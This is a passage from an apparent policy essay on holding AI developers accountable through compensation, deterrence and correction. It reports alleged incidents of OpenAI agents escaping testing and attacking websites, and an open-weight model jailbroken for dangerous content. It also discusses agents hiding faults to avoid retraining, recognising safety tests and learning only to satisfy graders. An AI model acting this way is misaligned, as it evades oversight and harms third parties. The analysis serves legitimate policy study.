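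In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski replies that estimating the data's contribution could bring back the difficulty of putting a price on privacy, which deletion avoids. She is probably right, but a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish Everalbum's face recognition from a general language model with a few stray photos in its training data.

Kaminski also suggests that deletion was partly a substitute for money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting courts to make companies give up profits. Money would often serve victims better. Under Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, authors were to receive money and the company had to delete the pirated books it had downloaded, but it could keep using its models, according to Andrews in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for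 AI data deletion*. Everalbum's users received no money, although the company's models were deleted.

### Repair without payment

Retraining does not hold a company fully accountable if it costs the company little and the victims receive nothing. It prevents future harm, which is valuable, but does not compensate for past losses. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring and delays, but none of that spending repaid Hugging Face.

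Cheap repairs can make a company less careful before release. Suppose a developer could find the double-withdrawal fault with $300,000 of testing. If it waits for complaints instead, the repair costs $50,000, but tenants lose $1 million first. A developer that pays only for the repair saves $250,000 by skipping the tests. If it also has to repay the tenants, skipping the tests costs it an extra $750,000.

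Companies might hesitate to repair a model if doing so looked like an admission of fault. The rules of evidence in American federal courts largely remove this worry by barring claimants from using a later repair to prove carelessness or a defect.

Repairing a model can also destroy evidence. The tenant's lawyer may need an expert to run the faulty version, which is impossible if the developer has overwritten it. The order against Everalbum let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve for litigation. Developers could likewise keep a secure, unused copy of a faulty model until any claims are resolved.

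### Verdict

Retraining, unlearning and deletion do not compensate victims. They can make compensation harder to get if the developer repairs the model silently or fails to keep the faulty version.

Retraining is a weak deterrent because it usually costs the developer far less than other people lose from the fault. Deletion is a stronger deterrent when a model is expensive to replace, but the severity of the penalty has little to do with the amount of harm, and the FTC now rarely threatens deletion.

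Retraining a model or restoring an earlier version can correct a fault quickly, but a filter can be more reliable when a simple rule describes the fault. Unlearning is much less dependable, especially for open-weight models. To show that a correction has worked, developers have to measure the fault in new situations and in real use, because the model may have learned only to satisfy its graders.

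## How greater autonomy changes the weight of each goal

Most proposals for holding AI accountable put pressure on someone who could have prevented the harm, such as the landlord who chose a rent-collecting agent or the engineer who set up a test environment. As agents do more by themselves, fewer people can prevent any particular harm. This affects how much compensation, deterrence and correction can each achieve, and which should come first.

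### Measuring autonomy

Outsiders can observe three aspects of an agent's autonomy: how long it works without help, how many steps it takes without human review, and how far its actions can affect third parties. These don't always go together. A coding agent on an isolated computer may work all night without review, but it can't harm a stranger. An agent that collects a tenant's rent can empty her bank account even though it works for only a few seconds a month.

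OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents.

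These figures show what agents can do, but people may let them do less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how customers used its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of its runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

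Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would take four irreversible ones. The estimate covers one company's models, Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half of them involved software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes.

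Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

### What changes as agents act alone

Negligence claims depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and the behaviour of autonomous agents is hard to foresee in detail. Lawyers can sometimes get around this by describing the harm broadly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI knew that its models do not behave predictably.

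*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) offers some precedent for this argument. The House of Lords let a boy claim damages for burns from a paraffin lamp that workmen had left in the street, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on the lamp, even though nobody could have predicted that it would explode.

The broad approach helps victims of break-ins, which developers now know to expect. It does less for victims of a kind of harm no agent has caused before, who may get no compensation unless the law stops requiring proof of fault. Deterrence also becomes less precise, because a developer can't guard against a specific harm it hasn't imagined, although it can limit what an agent can reach. Correction matters more, because engineers may not learn what to fix until the first failure.

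Users also lose control as they review fewer steps. A landlord who gets a monthly summary instead of approving every withdrawal cannot stop the second withdrawal. Penalising him might deter him from using agents at all, but only the developer or the software company could make the agent safer. Lior expected control to pass from developers to operators as agents spread, but greater autonomy pushes it back towards developers.

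The landlord is still the easiest person for the tenant to find, so it may make sense for him to repay her at once and then recover the money from the company responsible. He can also stop the agent, though he can't repair it. Even stopping it may become difficult, because agents can create further agents to help them, as Kolt points out, and some of these might keep working.

Copying has the largest effect on correction. Every copy of an agent can make the same mistake, whereas human employees mostly make their own. The rent-collecting agent took the rent twice from 20 of 50,000 tenants in a month. At that rate, it would take it twice from 2,000 tenants if it served five million. At $1,800 each, they would lose $3.6 million a month, or about $120,000 for each day the repair was late. The developer could fix every copy it controlled with a single update.

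Copying also makes claims more alike, which helps class actions and no-fault funds. If victims can combine their claims, copying strengthens deterrence, because the developer then faces the whole $3.6 million.

Large groups of agents may also cause harm together. California alleges that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in a message board, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, told the Senate hearing in September that future swarms could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, LaCasse reported.

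Such groups could cause losses greater than any company's assets. Most victims would then go unpaid, and the developer would be judgment-proof for most of the harm. Weil proposes near-miss damages to restore deterrence in such cases, but accepts that some routes to disaster are too indirect for any lawsuit. For example, a developer might publish research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading companies might then take less care to stay ahead. Correction can't undo an irreversible harm, so it helps only if a smaller failure comes first.

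Some agents may eventually consider penalties when deciding what to do, so penalties could deter the agents themselves. Kolt objects that penalties address motives, whereas agents often cause harm because they aren't competent at an unfamiliar task. A fine won't help a booking agent that fails to recognise a patient's married name. He also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that an agent built to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

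An agent with its own money could in principle compensate victims. But an agent that cared about its future might hide its faults to avoid retraining, which would make correction harder. LaCasse reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that models were already getting better at recognising safety tests.

### Four rival priorities

People who put deterrence first usually want to aim it at developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued at the September hearing that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The best argument for this priority is that developers alone decide how to train and test a model and whether to release it. If a catastrophe killed thousands of people, neither compensation nor correction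 could bring them back.

Deterrence has limits even when the developer can pay. Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, notes that a company can't keep all the benefits of its safety research, because competitors can use the same ideas. Liability alone would therefore produce too little of this research, so he suggests prizes and subsidies to make up the difference.

Advocates of no-fault compensation start with the victim's needs. Courts may take years to decide who is liable for an agent's mistakes. A large developer can wait that long, but a tenant whose car payment has bounced cannot. She didn't choose the agent and gained nothing from it, so it is unfair to make her bear the loss while liability is undecided. A fund could pay her now and leave the companies to dispute who owes the money. The main weakness is that a fund may go on paying for the same fault for years.

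The case for putting correction first is that every copy of a system keeps making the same mistake while liability is argued in court. Hobbhahn's recommendations to the Senate would support this priority, since he wants independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development so that they can find faults early. But correction alone would leave past victims uncompensated and give developers little reason to be careful before release.

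Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want to give agents incentives of their own, because the people behind them can't foresee everything the agents will do. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. No list of instructions could rule out every dishonest way of doing this. An agent that expected to lose something by breaking the law might avoid illegal methods its user had never thought of. For this to work, though, the agent would have to understand the law, and courts would have to identify whose goals had led to the harm (the problem of thick identity).

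### Whether existing law can adapt

Petrin (2026), a corporate law scholar, is less convinced that AI needs new kinds of liability. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, he argues that courts can usually trace harm to a company's failure in designing, training, testing, choosing or supervising a system. He sees two narrow gaps: unforeseeable harm that occurs despite everyone taking reasonable care, and offences that require intent or knowledge that nobody had.

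The Hugging Face intrusion has already exposed the gap over intent. The gap for unforeseeable harm will probably widen as agents act with less direction.

Petrin also explains that company liability often depends on finding a human wrongdoer. In Canada and Britain, the victim generally has to show that some person acting for the company did wrong, unless a special rule makes the company liable without proof of fault. Some American courts have instead combined what several employees did or knew, though others have been reluctant to.

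Combining employees' knowledge could matter for a company like OpenAI, where one team's early observations never fully reached the leaders who needed them. Perhaps the company as a whole knew enough to be at fault, though no individual did.

Petrin is persuasive about serious harms that a company could have prevented with ordinary care. But courts can adapt the law only when someone brings a case, so they do little about losses too small to sue over. They also can't make a company pay more than it has.

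### Small losses and a single disaster

Suppose an agent that pays household bills sometimes charges the wrong saved card, such as a former flatmate's. Every day 1,000 people lose $60 each. Without outside pressure, the developer takes 30 days to find and fix the fault, but could do it in three. Only one victim in 50 makes a claim.

Suppose a different agent, with access to industrial control systems, causes an irreversible disaster that costs $1 trillion. The agent's developer has $50 billion. Before release, the developer could have bought a $200 million safeguard that would have cut the chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%.

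| Priority | Wrong card | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deter the developer through damages | Claims over 30 days cost it only $36,000 | The safeguard saves it $50 million in expected damages, a quarter of the cost |
| Compensate without proof of fault | All 30,000 victims get $60, but the fault lasts 30 days | The developer can pay at most 5% of the losses |
| Correct the system | 27,000 people keep their money, but few of the other 3,000 get theirs back | Helps only if a smaller failure gives warning |
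| Give the agent incentives | No effect if the agent believes it has the right card | Helps only if the agent foresees the disaster and wants to avoid the penalty |

In the wrong-card case, correction should come first, because fixing the fault in three days prevents $1.62 million of the $1.8 million in losses. Repaying everyone harmed in those three days would cost $180,000. If the developer had to refund them automatically, it would also have a reason to test its next agent more carefully, so compensation would provide some deterrence without a lawsuit.

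Compensation takes priority over correction if the developer would have fixed the fault within hours anyway. A regulator would then do more good by making sure that victims got their money back. Compensation also comes first when each loss is serious and the harm has already happened. A patient whose cancer spread after an agent deleted her appointment needs money for treatment, however quickly the developer repairs the agent for other people.

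Deterrence should come first for the disaster, but damages are the wrong way to provide it. The safeguard saves the developer $50 million in expected damages but still has a net cost of $150 million. If inspectors caught half the developers that skipped it, a fine of just over $300 million would make the safeguard worth buying. A developer with $50 billion could pay that fine, although it couldn't pay for the disaster.

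Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety rules have an advantage over liability when a wrongdoer couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued, while the reverse is true when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. Both conditions apply to AI. Regulators could therefore start with precautions they understand and can check, and rely on liability for the rest.

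For the disaster, correction ranks second because it depends on a warning that may never come. Compensation ranks last because the developer could pay for so little of the damage, and money can't replace most of what the victims lost. Governments would still have to support the survivors.

Giving agents their own incentives ranks low in both cases, although it could become more important for highly capable agents that knowingly break the law. Even then, a developer would have to show that the incentives worked before anyone relied on them to prevent a disaster.

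It is often hard to know how capable an agent is, and therefore which kind of harm to prepare for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A regulator that waited for a precise measurement before requiring the safeguard might act too late.

### How the goals help and hinder each other

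Correction needs someone with a reason to carry it out. Fixing the wrong-card fault might mean taking engineers away from a new product, and a developer that loses nothing from the fault may delay the fix. If it has to refund $60,000 a day, it has a reason to start immediately. The refund claims would also help its engineers find the fault, for example by showing that every victim had once shared an account with the user. A fund that neither charged the developer nor told it about the claims would remove both the incentive and this information.

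Correction also depends on disclosure, which fear of liability can discourage. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), California claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. Because the state is using OpenAI's own count against it, other developers may decide not to count their incidents.

Because immunity for developers would weaken deterrence, it would be better to require them to report incidents, punish hiding an incident more heavily than having one, and keep blame-free investigation for employees. American law falls well short of this. 葉 reported that Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that nothing requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them. Kokotajlo asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third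 parties.

Large penalties can also use up money a company needs to compensate victims. If a developer with $100 million owes victims $80 million and the state fines it $60 million, it cannot pay both in full.

| Who gets paid first | Victims receive | State receives |
|---|---|---|
| The state | $40 million | $60 million |
| Neither (they share in proportion) | $57 million | $43 million |
| The victims | $80 million | $20 million |

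When an American company is liquidated, bankruptcy law generally puts ordinary claims for compensation ahead of fines. That order doesn't help the people owed compensation if the company paid the fine a year before it failed.

Prosecutors can reduce the conflict by giving up part of a penalty. In 2020 the US Justice Department settled with Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin. The department agreed to reduce a $2 billion forfeiture by up to $1.775 billion for value that the company passed to state and local governments through its bankruptcy. Courts could similarly reduce an AI developer's fine by whatever the developer had paid to victims.

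Correction can reduce compensation too, because a shutdown ends the revenue a developer would use to pay its victims. In the wrong-card case, a regulator could avoid most of this conflict by ordering the developer to switch off only payments from saved cards.

### When the developer has failed

It makes sense to put most of the responsibility on developers only while they exist and control their models. Suppose the company behind a booking agent goes bankrupt and 400 clinics go on using it. Nobody fixes the agent any more, and only the clinics can stop it from deleting appointments. Once they have had a reasonable time to replace it, they should be responsible for the harm it causes. They could probably be held liable under existing law, because the failures that Petrin lists include choosing and supervising an AI system badly.

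Patients harmed before the bankruptcy would depend mainly on the developer's insurance or bond. They might get nothing from a company that bought the model, because American bankruptcy courts can often approve the sale of assets free of earlier claims. Lawmakers could at least bar the buyer from putting the agent back into service until it corrects the faults it knows about.

A government might also take over a developer. Weil points out that many governments would be immune from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Victims would then depend on whatever compensation the legislature chose to provide. Correction would depend on whether legislators, courts or inspectors could see what the agents were doing and order changes.

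### When the model is open-weight

The developer of an open-weight model may have plenty of money but no control over the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. According to 葉, the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Hugging Face's experience supports their argument, since it used an open-weight model to analyse an attack on its systems after commercial models refused to help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open-weight models are more likely to have the opposite effect. He may be right about the most capable models, though his company sells access to closed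 models and would benefit from limits on open-weight competitors.

Responsibility should probably depend on what each party could still control. The developer decides whether to release the weights and can first test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, so liability for a careless release could still deter the developer. Someone who removes the safeguards, or sells access to the altered model, should be responsible for what the altered model does. A clinic that runs an unaltered copy can install fixes and supervise the agent, so it should be responsible for failing to do either.

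Making the developer pay for every later misuse would compensate more victims, but it might also end open releases by companies that courts can reach, while developers abroad could continue theirs. Weil notes that a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country may be hard to enforce, so victims would often have to seek compensation from a local deployer or a public fund.

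If an anonymous criminal runs the altered copy, nobody may be able to repair or withdraw it, and the best available correction may be to fix the systems it attacks. According to 葉, an executive from the cybersecurity firm Dragos told the Senate hearing that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials. Whichever model the next attacker uses, a water company can limit login attempts and keep its controls off the public internet.
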